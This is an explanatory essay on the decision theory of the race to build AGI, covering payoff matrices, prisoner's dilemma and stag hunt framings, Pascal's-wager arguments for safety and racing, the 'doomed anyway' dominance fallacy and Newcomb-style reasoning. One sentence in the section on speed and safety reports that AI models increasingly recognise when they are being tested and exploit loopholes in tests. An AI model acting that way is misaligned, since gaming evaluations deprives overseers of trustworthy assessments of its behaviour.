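# Racing or cooperating on safe AGI: a developer's payoffs and the Pascal's-wager argument for safety

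## The developer's choice and its four outcomes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the economically and militarily important thinking that people do. Several large technology companies say they aim to build it, and governments, especially those of the United States and China, treat the outcome as a matter of national strategy. People disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether present methods will lead to it.

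The contest to build AGI is a race because much of the expected reward goes to whoever finishes first. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, lists what a first mover might gain: influence over technical standards, new markets, leverage over other states and a military edge. As an example of the pressure, it cites Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, who pushed the company's AI staff towards 60-hour weeks to win.

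A developer, meaning whoever decides how fast to build AGI, can broadly either race, building as fast as possible, or hold back, giving up speed for safety and, in some models, stopping altogether. The developer is usually a company, though Abraham and colleagues model two states as the developers.

Many people inside the race would like it to go more slowly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on a Saturday that September. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that each company could in theory have slowed down by itself at any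 time. The companies' proposals instead depended on slowing down together, with some help from government.

### Why speed is thought to cost safety

The simplest reason is that a company has a limited number of researchers and chips. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economic model of competing firms, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety, and spending on safety slows the firm down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces its model back to economic research on patent races from 1979 onwards, and treats underinvestment in safety by competing firms as a familiar mechanism.

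Safety also takes time that money cannot fully replace. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because AI models now more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer in a hurry has fewer chances to notice this and is under pressure to release the product whatever the tests show. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, revised their scores after concluding that competition could lead to quite severe harms through corner-cutting on safety and pressure to deploy. This is an expert's judgement, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of haste adds.

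It is therefore plausible that speed increases danger, but Abraham and colleagues list this as an assumption. They note that the best strategies might change if speed turned out not to raise the risk. They also mention that minor accidents might provoke a public backlash that stalls the hasty developer.

In most of these accounts, the danger depends on what developers do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a system depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can inspect it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, and he uses this argument to explain why he builds AI at all, so he has an interest in it being true. But it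 is hard to see how it could be false. It matters for everything that follows because it means the probability of catastrophe, q, can change with the developer's choice.

### The outcome table

Suppose somebody builds AGI. Either the developer in question or a rival builds it first, and the AGI is either safe or catastrophic. Safe means that it does what its builder intends and causes no catastrophe. The entries below are the developer's payoffs in these four outcomes.

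| | The AGI is safe | The AGI is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer arrives first** | W | −K |
| **A rival arrives first** | L | −K |

W is the payoff for building safe AGI first, L is the payoff when a rival builds it first, and K, a positive number, is the harm a catastrophe does to one developer.

The two cells on the right are identical because a fatal AGI harms everyone, whoever builds it. This invites comparison with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that belief in God is the better bet for someone unsure whether God exists. Treating the two cells as identical assumes that only the first AGI matters, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, states explicitly. On this assumption, no later, better system can undo the damage done by an uncontrolled first AGI, while a safe first AGI keeps every later one safe.

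Some models are less stark. Abraham and colleagues subtract a shared loss from each side's payoff, so the first mover still receives more than the second even after a disaster. This fits a disaster that the winner survives with its winnings intact, but not extinction.

On the left-hand side, models differ on how far L lies below W and on whether L is positive or negative. Abraham and colleagues make L positive, because a country that comes second can still adopt AGI and use it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a winner-takes-all model, the second mover's market share is close to zero. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, L equals −W, on the assumption that the winner will use its AGI to take its gains from the loser. Some developers also care who the rival is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that abstaining might leave AI to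 authoritarian powers, which in effect assigns a low value to L.

The table has no cell for a world in which nobody builds AGI, which Abraham and colleagues rule out by assumption. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets both sides stop and gives each a payoff of zero if they do. Whether a model allows this outcome affects what "holding back" can achieve in it.

To compare gambles over these outcomes, one needs expected value: the sum of an act's payoffs, each weighted by its probability given that act. Take W = 10, L = 2 and K = 10, figures chosen only for easy arithmetic. A developer that is sure to arrive first, with one chance in eight of catastrophe, faces this gamble:

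| | Safe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff** | 10 | −10 |
| **Probability** | 7/8 | 1/8 |

A choice that gains W with probability 1 − q and loses K with probability q has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qK. If q is 1/8 and W and K are both 10, the expected value is 7/8 × 10 − 1/8 × 10 = 7.5. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the first developer to deploy AGI receives a payoff of the same form, minus the money it has invested.

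### The game matrix

A developer can choose only how fast to develop AGI, not which cell of the outcome table it ends up in. It cannot, for example, decide to arrive first with a safe AGI. Its rival is also choosing how fast to go. Their choices form a second table, again with four cells showing one developer's payoffs. The rival's payoffs are the mirror image.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
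|---|---|---|
| **The developer holds back** | R | S |
| **The developer races** | T | P |

The letters are the traditional ones, as used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). R is the reward for joint restraint, T is the temptation to race alone, P is the punishment when both race, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for holding back alone.

Much confusion about the AGI race comes from reading one of these tables as if it were the other. The most common mistake is to set T (racing alone) equal to W (winning safely). *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, starts from a matrix in which racing alone earns the top score of 4, but then objects that a racer gets the 4 only if it solves the safety problem, and that racing makes a solution less likely. The true expected payoff might be nearer 1. The opposite mistake is to assume that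 holding back guarantees an outcome in the safe column, when a reckless rival may still finish first and fail.

Getting from outcomes to acts takes one more step, the weighting by probabilities. Keep W = 10, L = 2 and K = 10. Assume that a lone racer always arrives first, that two developers who act alike have equal chances, that AGI is safe if both hold back, and that it turns out catastrophic one time in eight if anyone races. Then:

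- R = 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 2 = 6
- T = 7/8 × 10 − 1/8 × 10 = 7.5
- S = 7/8 × 2 − 1/8 × 10 = 0.5
- P = 7/8 × 6 − 1/8 × 10 = 4

None of these four numbers appears in the outcome table. Abraham and colleagues do the same kind of calculation, but with the milder assumption that a developer that holds back alone still has some chance, below one half, of reaching AGI first.

### Four games from one set of outcomes

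Here is the resulting game with both sides' payoffs, the developer's first.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer holds back** | 6, 6 | 0.5, 7.5 |
| **The developer races** | 7.5, 0.5 | 4, 4 |

Racing earns a developer 7.5 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and 4 rather than 0.5 if the rival races. One act dominates another when it does at least as well in every possible case and better in some, and the dominance is strict when it does better in every case. Racing therefore strictly dominates holding back. Both developers race and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back.

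The outcome in which both sides race is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. A developer that switched to holding back would see its payoff drop from 4 to 0.5. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 6 to 7.5 by racing.

A game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess.

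Now let the chance of catastrophe when anyone races be one in four instead of one in eight, and change nothing else.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer holds back** | 6, 6 | −1, 5 |
| **The developer races** | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |

Neither act dominates any longer. Holding back is better against a rival that holds back, by 6 to 5, and racing is better against a rival that races, by 2 to −1. There are two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and both sides prefer joint restraint. This is a stag hunt, in which R > T, P > S and R > P. Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau, who described hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can go after a hare alone. In a stag hunt, nobody is tempted to cheat a partner who is certain to cooperate, but it is hard to be certain that a partner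 will.

Two further games complete the set. The table gives one developer's payoffs in each.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmony: the developer holds back** | 6 | −1 |
| **Harmony: the developer races** | 5 | −2 |
| **Deadlock: the developer holds back** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Deadlock: the developer races** | 7.5 | 4 |

In harmony, holding back is the developer's better choice whether or not the rival races. The figures are those of the stag hunt above, except that a second racer adds its own dangers and raises the chance of catastrophe from one in four to one in two. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, harmony arises only when catastrophe is certain, provided that the winner's AGI alone decides everyone's fate. Its author grants in the comments that harmony could cover a wider range of risks if a loser's faulty system could also cause the catastrophe.

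In deadlock, racing dominates and both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The risk is again one in eight, but joint restraint now delays AGI so long that it is worth 3 to each developer instead of 6. A treaty to hold back would make both sides worse off by their own payoffs, so there is no dilemma. Someone who thinks the danger is slight and that delay greatly reduces AGI's value may well believe that the real race is a deadlock.

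All four games use the same W, L and K. They differ in the probability of catastrophe under each pair of choices and, for deadlock, in how much a developer loses by waiting. So anyone who calls the AGI race a prisoner's dilemma needs evidence about both the prizes and the probabilities.

Before considering its rival's reasoning, a developer has to ask whether safety is the better bet, given what it believes about W, L, K and the effect of its own speed on q. Its rival faces the same question, and two developers who each reason well may still reach an outcome neither wants. The temptation to race seems to come from the gap between W and L. Would a guaranteed share in the benefits of a rival's safe AGI narrow that gap enough to change the answer?

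## How the wager for safety is built

The argument that safety is the better bet is modeled on the wager in the French mathematician Blaise Pascal's *Pensées* (1670). Pascal gave several arguments within a few pages, and whether the comparison helps the case for safety depends on which one is meant. The philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished three of them in 1972, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* largely follows his division.

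### Three arguments for betting on God

The simplest argument is that betting on God dominates betting against him. If God exists, someone who bets on him gains everything, and if God does not exist, Pascal says, that person loses nothing. Nobody then needs to know how likely God is. But a religious life takes time and rules out some pleasures, so anyone who would miss them has a reason to care about the odds.

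Pascal's next argument assumes an even chance of winning a finite prize. A gambler who stakes one life for an even chance of winning three should play, because the expected winnings are one and a half lives, more than the one staked.

The argument that people usually mean by "Pascal's wager" makes the prize infinite. Hacking called it the argument from dominating expectation, and Pasternack, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, treats it as the typical formulation. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, set it out in three premises:

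1. Either God exists or he does not, and one can bet on him or against him. Betting on God pays an infinite amount if he exists. The other three payoffs are finite.
2. Reason requires one to give God's existence some probability above zero.
3. Reason requires one to choose the act with the highest expected value.

It seems to follow that one must bet on God. However small the probability that God exists, even one in a trillion, that probability times infinity is still infinite, whereas betting against God has only a finite expected value.

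### The same bet with AGI

Suppose a developer does not know whether AGI is dangerous, where "dangerous" means that it will cause a catastrophe if the developer races but not if they hold back. Here are some invented payoffs.

| | AGI is not dangerous | AGI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer races** | 10 | −100 |
| **The developer holds back** | 6 | 6 |

Racing yields a payoff of W = 10 if the AGI is safe and a loss of K = 100 if it causes a catastrophe. Holding back yields 6 in either case. That is 4 less than racing to a safe AGI, and the difference might reflect lost sales and a greater chance of arriving second.

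Holding back does not dominate, because it is worse by 4 if AGI is not dangerous. The slogan that safety is the better bet "whatever happens" is therefore false of this table, and would be true only if safety were free. The wager for safety has to be an argument from expected value:

1. The payoffs are those in the table.
2. The probability that AGI is dangerous is above 3.6%.
3. The developer should choose the act with the highest expected value.

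So the developer should hold back. The 3.6% comes from comparing the expected values of racing and holding back. Let p be the probability that AGI is dangerous. Racing has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p, while holding back is worth 6 whatever p is. Holding back is therefore better when 10 − 110p < 6, which means p is greater than 4/110, or about 3.6%. Racing is worth 8.9 if p is 1%, which is more than 6, but only −1 if p is 10%.

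More generally, if holding back has a payoff of H, the threshold is (W − H)/(W + K). The numerator is what the developer gives up by holding back if there was no danger, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst payoffs from racing. The threshold falls to 0.4% if the catastrophe is ten times worse (K = 1,000) and rises to 20% if it is ten times milder (K = 10).

The wager for safety needs a particular probability and some evidence for it, whereas Pascal's famous argument needs only a probability above zero. This makes the safety wager closer to Pascal's finite bet of one life against three. It doesn't require making sense of an infinite payoff, and it lets a critic identify which number is wrong.

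### What becomes of the objections to Pascal

Hájek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), argued that the infinite argument's conclusion does not follow even if all its premises are true. Suppose someone tosses a coin and bets on God only if it lands heads. This plan also has infinite expected value, because half of infinity is infinity. So does betting on God only if one particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Perhaps anything a person does leaves some chance of ending up a believer. Every act would then have the same infinite expected value, and the argument would give no reason to prefer piety.

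The problem is worse for AGI. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben states an infinite version of the case against building it: a plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and AI might plausibly destroy humanity. But no developer can reduce the chance of catastrophe to exactly zero. If extinction counts as minus infinity, a company that runs a 0.01% risk has the same expected value as one that runs a 50% risk, minus infinity. Developers would then have no reason to be careful, so K has to be finite, though it may be very large.

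Another old complaint against Pascal is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish belief in the wrong one. Defenders try to shorten the list. Jeff Jordan, whose defence Pasternack discusses, does so by appealing to tradition. The AI equivalent of a rival god is a catastrophe that caution itself brings about, and Leben supplies one: humanity might die of something that only a superintelligent AI could have prevented. Once both catastrophes are plausible, he argues, the infinities cancel, leaving the ordinary benefits of AI to decide the matter in favour of building it. (Hájek and Jackson cite his article as an argument against pursuing AI, which is only its first half.)

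The cancelling does not work with infinite payoffs, because two acts that are each worth minus infinity are tied, and adding a finite benefit to one leaves them tied. With finite payoffs, the catastrophes cancel only if they happen to be equally bad and equally likely. Someone who thinks everyone has a 10% chance of being killed by AI, and a 1% chance of being killed for lack of it, still sees a difference in risk of nine percentage points. A milder form of the objection still holds, because whoever fills in the bottom row of the table must include the dangers of waiting and cannot just write 6 twice.

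The remaining case is a developer who gives the danger a tiny probability. Hájek and Jackson point out that a large enough finite prize would serve Pascal's argument as well as an infinite one, because he has finitely many readers and one of them must assign the lowest positive probability to God's existence. Likewise, a large enough finite K can persuade this developer. If they put the danger at one in a million, K needs to be about 4 million.

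Arguments like this face the problem illustrated by Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks the promise has one chance in 10 quadrillion of being true. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

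Most people feel that something has gone wrong, but philosophers disagree about what. One remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson report problems with this remedy, including an argument that anyone who adopts it can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Some philosophers would rather accept the mugger's arithmetic.

The wager for safety doesn't require settling this question if the chance of disaster is not tiny, and people who worry about AI usually put that chance at 1%, 10% or more. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the subject as a Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't show that the true figure is above 3.6%.

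A developer needs a further probability, however: the chance that its own restraint prevents the catastrophe. The table assumes that restraint always works. Suppose instead that, if AGI is dangerous, holding back averts the catastrophe with probability a, and otherwise the developer loses 100 just as if it had raced, perhaps because a rival builds the same system. Restraint then gains 106 with probability a if AGI is dangerous, and costs 4 if it is not. It is the better bet when 106ap is greater than 4(1 − p), which gives these thresholds:

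| Chance that restraint averts the catastrophe (a) | Hold back if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 1/2 | 7% |
| 1/10 | 27% |
| 1/100 | 79% |

A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% should hold back if its restraint has a 50% chance of working, but should race if that chance is 10%. If the chance that restraint works is only one in a million, the argument for it becomes a case of Pascal's mugging, even if catastrophe is quite likely.

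### The wager for racing

Company leaders make the opposite bet in public. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, whether the industry was about to build too many data centres. Pichai answered that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, and that Google could put any surplus equipment to other uses. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took a similar view in September 2025. He said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that it would be worse to plan for superintelligence in five years and find it possible in three (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*).

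Both men weigh a bounded loss against an immense gain. Suppose that building early is worth $2 trillion if superintelligence comes early and wastes $200 billion if it doesn't. Building early is then the better bet if the chance of early superintelligence is above 200/2,200, or about 9%. This seems sound as business reasoning, but the worst outcome it includes is wasted money, not catastrophe. The case for spending more also doesn't justify taking less care, since a company could spend some of the money on safety.

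A stronger wager for racing is that the prize is worth the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom (2026) makes this case most carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, with about 170,000 deaths every day.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person now has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97.1%.

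This is the threshold formula from the wager for safety with different numbers. W is 1,400 years, H is 40, and K is 0 because the dead have no years left. The threshold for tolerable risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33.3%.

"Never" is an easy opponent, since many people who want more caution want AGI later, not never. Bostrom therefore lets the launch wait t years while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction g each year. Expected remaining life is then:

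40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − x(1 − g)^t)

The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and by the chance that the launch goes well. These are some of the delays that give the longest expected life, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
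|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| **10%** | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In the model, if the risk from launching is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, one more year of research lowers it by about 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die. A fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so about 2% of people die who would have survived an immediate launch. The two effects nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months. If research makes no progress, waiting has no benefit, and under the model an immediate launch is best even at a risk of 95%.

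These results depend heavily on how much people value the distant centuries. If each future year counts 3% less than the year before it, the best choice at a 50% risk with no safety progress changes from "launch at once" to "never launch". In his later models, Bostrom also assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to move quickly to AGI and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

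Bostrom explicitly counts only people who are already alive. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that many people, himself included, also care about future generations. To include them, suppose that humanity's survival is worth a further 100,000 years of descendants' lives for each person now living, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. W and H both rise by 100,000, the gap between them stays at 1,360, and the tolerable risk in the simple model falls from 97.1% to about 1.3%.

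Häggström also suspects that most people would find the trade absurd rather than name a risk they would accept, and he thinks no one should make it without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is an objection to the third premise, the rule of choosing the highest expected value, and it would hold even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right.

What is best for humanity also differs from what is best for one developer to do. If a rival is a month behind with an equally safe system, a developer's haste brings the cure forward by one month, and the developer gets credit only for the lives saved in that month. The wager for racing has to be corrected for this, just as the wager for safety has to include the probability a.

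### Comparing the two wagers

Each wager can look unanswerable on its own because it puts only one of the two enormous numbers in the table. The formula (W − H)/(W + K) can include both. In this table, as in the first, holding back removes the danger completely.

| Prize for racing safely (W) | Payoff for holding back (H) | Cost of catastrophe (K) | Hold back if the probability of danger is above |
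|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 100,000 | 0.4% |

A huge prize favours racing only to the extent that holding back would forfeit it. The threshold is never higher than (W − H)/W, the share of the prize that safety gives up. A precaution that gives up 1% of the prize is worth taking whenever it removes a danger of more than 1%, whether the prize is ten dollars or a thousand years of life. Even a catastrophe of enormous size K gives a developer little reason to hold back if its restraint would almost certainly change nothing.

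A developer therefore has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is if it races, how much holding back would lower that probability, and how much of the prize it would give up by holding back. The last two depend partly on what its rivals do. Some people who favour racing try to avoid these estimates by arguing that if AGI is going to be fatal, they are doomed anyway and lose nothing by hurrying.

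## Why dominance fails when the choice changes the odds

According to the "doomed anyway" argument, a developer should race whether AGI turns out safe or catastrophic. If it turns out safe, a developer does better to have raced, because it is more likely to have arrived first. If it turns out catastrophic, everyone is doomed anyway, and a developer that raced at least made more money beforehand. The following invented payoffs illustrate the argument.

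| | AGI turns out safe | AGI turns out catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer races** | 10 | −100 |
| **The developer holds back** | 6 | −105 |

Racing is better by 4 in the left column and by 5 in the right. It therefore looks like the dominant act, and the choice seems to require no probabilities.

People have made the same mistake about other dangers. *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* (Charlow, 2022) discusses a version that the philosopher Michael Dummett described in 1964. During an air raid, a man reasons that he will either be killed or not. If he is going to be killed, any precautions will fail, and if he is not, he doesn't need them. He concludes that precautions are pointless. But some people survive air raids because they took precautions. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of a student who decides not to study for an exam because he reasons that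 studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail.

### The missing premise

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey identified what these arguments lack in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". His example was nuclear disarmament. Someone argues that if war comes, it will be less terrible without nuclear weapons, and if peace lasts, it will be better without them too, since there can be no nuclear accidents. They conclude that the country should disarm, because disarming is better in both cases. But this reasoning leaves out the possibility that nuclear weapons make war less likely, as people who believe in deterrence think.

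Jeffrey, quoted in the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), said the argument needs the extra premise that the probabilities of war and peace are the same "no matter which act is performed". Dominance reasoning is valid when this independence condition holds. Otherwise, an act that is better in every case can still be the worse choice if it makes the bad cases more likely.

Titelbaum illustrates the example with these payoffs, and with the probabilities that a believer in deterrence might assign.

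| | War | Peace | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −100 (probability 10%) | 0 (probability 90%) | −10 |
| **Disarm** | −50 (probability 80%) | 50 (probability 20%) | −30 |

Disarming is better by 50 in each column, yet arming has the higher expected value. With these payoffs, arming is the better choice only if it lowers the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. If disarming raised the chance of war only from 10% to 40%, its expected value would be 10, against −10 for arming.

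The argument for disarming is therefore incomplete, but disarming could still be right. Jeffrey also described how a supporter of disarmament could supply the missing premise, by arguing that nuclear weapons raise the chance of accidental war as much as they lower the chance of deliberate war. The chance of war would then be the same with or without the weapons, and the dominance argument would be valid. But this premise is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

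### Redrawing the developer's table

The "doomed anyway" argument would also be valid if the developer's choice did not affect the probability of catastrophe. Racing would then be better by between 4 and 5, whatever the probability or size of the catastrophe, because the developer would face the same risk either way.

Now suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 20% if the developer races and 5% if it holds back. The expected values are:

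- Racing: 80% × 10 − 20% × 100 = −12
- Holding back: 95% × 6 − 5% × 105 = 0.45

Holding back is better by more than 12, although it has the lower payoff in both columns, because the choice changes how likely each column is. A developer that holds back is usually in the left column, where it gets 6, and is in the right column only a quarter as often as one that races.

One can avoid the mistake by choosing columns that the developer cannot affect. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this a requirement for any adequate decision table. "AGI turns out safe" fails the test, because whether AGI turns out safe depends partly on what the developer does. These columns pass it:

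| | Safe either way (80%) | Safe only if the developer holds back (15%) | Catastrophic either way (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer races** | 10 | −100 | −100 | −12 |
| **The developer holds back** | 6 | 6 | −105 | 0.45 |

The expected values are the same as before, but racing no longer dominates. It is better by 4 in the left column and by 5 in the right column, but worse by 106 in the middle column. "Doomed anyway" is true only in the right column, which has a 5% probability. Someone who makes this argument leaves out the middle column, where the developer is doomed only because it raced.

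Charlow points out that each step in an argument of this kind can sound true by itself. If a catastrophe is coming, it seems better to have raced, and it also seems better if things will turn out well. He concludes that the person has set up the decision wrongly, even if every sentence in the argument is acceptable. This may explain why intelligent people still accept the argument, since they check the steps and find nothing wrong.

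### How much difference can one developer make?

Someone who favours racing can accept all of this and dispute the 15%. If the other companies will race whatever this developer does, its restraint may lower the total risk only from 20% to 18%. Holding back is then worth 82% × 6 − 18% × 105, or about −14, while racing is still worth −12. Racing is the better choice in this case, and the reasoning is valid, unlike the dominance argument.

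With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if it lowers the total risk by at least 3.8 percentage points, to about 16.2% or less. As with the wager for safety, the better choice depends on how much the developer's own restraint changes the total risk.

The size of the change depends partly on who arrives first. Suppose that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if a racing developer builds it, and a 5% chance if a careful one does. If a developer's care affects only its own system, holding back lowers the total risk by 15 percentage points multiplied by its chance of still arriving first. A two-point reduction therefore implies about a 13% chance of arriving first, and the developer would need about a 25% chance for holding back to be worthwhile. Restraint therefore looks better for a developer with a comfortable lead, and futile for one that is far behind.

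Holding back might even raise the total risk. If a developer is sure to win by racing and sure to lose to a rival by holding back, and its own AGI has a 20% risk while the rival's has a 30% risk, then holding back adds ten percentage points of risk and is worth about −27. The danger that a less careful rival would win is the best reason a safety-minded company can give for racing. But each company can believe that its rivals are less careful than it is, and at least some of them must be wrong.

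But a developer that finds a way to make AGI safer can publish it, and its rivals may use it. Suppose that half the benefit of its safety work carries over to a rival that does none of its own. The rival's risk falls from 20% to 12.5%, and holding back is worth about −8, compared with −12 for racing, even if the careful developer never builds AGI first. If the careful developer gets only 2 from the rival's safe AGI, instead of 6, holding back is still slightly better than racing, at about −11.4.

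In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) built a model with this feature in response to an argument she had heard from friends. They accepted that a race might well kill everyone. But they said that in the small share of worlds where people survive, it matters enormously who is in control, so it is worth racing for control.

This argument is a subtler version of "doomed anyway", and it has the same gap, since racing may reduce the small chance of survival. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to a developer, and a world in which people survive is worth 80 on average if the developer raced, because the developer is then more likely to be in control, and 60 if it held back. Racing is better only if it preserves more than three quarters of the chance of survival. Racing would be a mistake if it cut that chance from 10% to 7%.

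In Grace's model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. She chose a case that sounds like a reason to race:

- The rival puts all its effort into speed.
- A developer that does the same has an even chance of arriving first, and one that puts everything into safety has no chance.
- An unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
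- The rival has a 5% chance of spoiling the outcome even if its AGI is safe.

The developer's best choice in this case is still to put everything into safety. Doing so gives up its chance of winning but moves the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than that chance.

Grace says that her models probably aren't very good, and that the answer changes with many of the numbers. The payoffs measure how well the world turns out, so losing the race matters very little if the rival would use a safe AGI almost as well as the developer would. A company that cares mainly about its own profits, and expects little profit if it loses, could use the same probabilities and decide to race.

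### What if the rival thinks the same way?

In all these examples, the developer's choice changes the odds by causing something to happen. The choice might also be evidence about the odds. If a rival company reasons similarly, a developer that decides to hold back has some evidence that the rival is deciding to hold back too. Should that evidence count as a reason for restraint?

Philosophers have argued about this question since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. They may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

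Under evidential decision theory, the best act is the one with the highest expected value given that the agent does it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the player should take one. Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so the player should take both. The philosopher James Joyce writes that agents should choose actions that "causally promote desirable outcomes", even if those actions are signs of bad outcomes they do not cause.

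Jeffrey's original theory was evidential. Skyrms (1990) explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Jeffrey wanted to handle cases like disarmament without relying on any idea of causation. His theory works well for disarmament and for the developer's table, where the act changes the odds, and causal theory gives the same answers there. The theories disagree when an act is evidence of something it cannot influence, as in Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Titelbaum cites, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes in that problem and 21.3% favoured taking one, while the rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

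*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In Lewis's version, two people can each take or leave their own $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves theirs. Neither can affect what the other does. For each person, the other takes the place of Newcomb's predictor. If the two think alike, one's choice is good evidence of what the other will do.

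Evidential decision theory advises leaving the $1,000 whenever the chance that both people choose alike is above 50.05%, so the two need not be very similar. Lewis thought it rational to take the $1,000 no matter how alike they were or how certain they were of choosing alike.

For two developers the required likeness is much greater, because the payoffs are different. Let c be the probability that the rival makes the same choice as the developer, whichever choice that is. The evidential expected value is cR + (1 − c)S for holding back and cP + (1 − c)T for racing. Holding back is better when c is above (T − S)/((T − P) + (R − S)). The table gives this threshold for three games.

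| Game | Evidential theory advises restraint if c is above |
|---|---|
| **Lewis's two people** | 50.05% |
| **The prisoner's dilemma with T = 7.5, R = 6, P = 4 and S = 0.5** | 78% |
| **Two developers who each remove two points of risk by holding back** | 95% |

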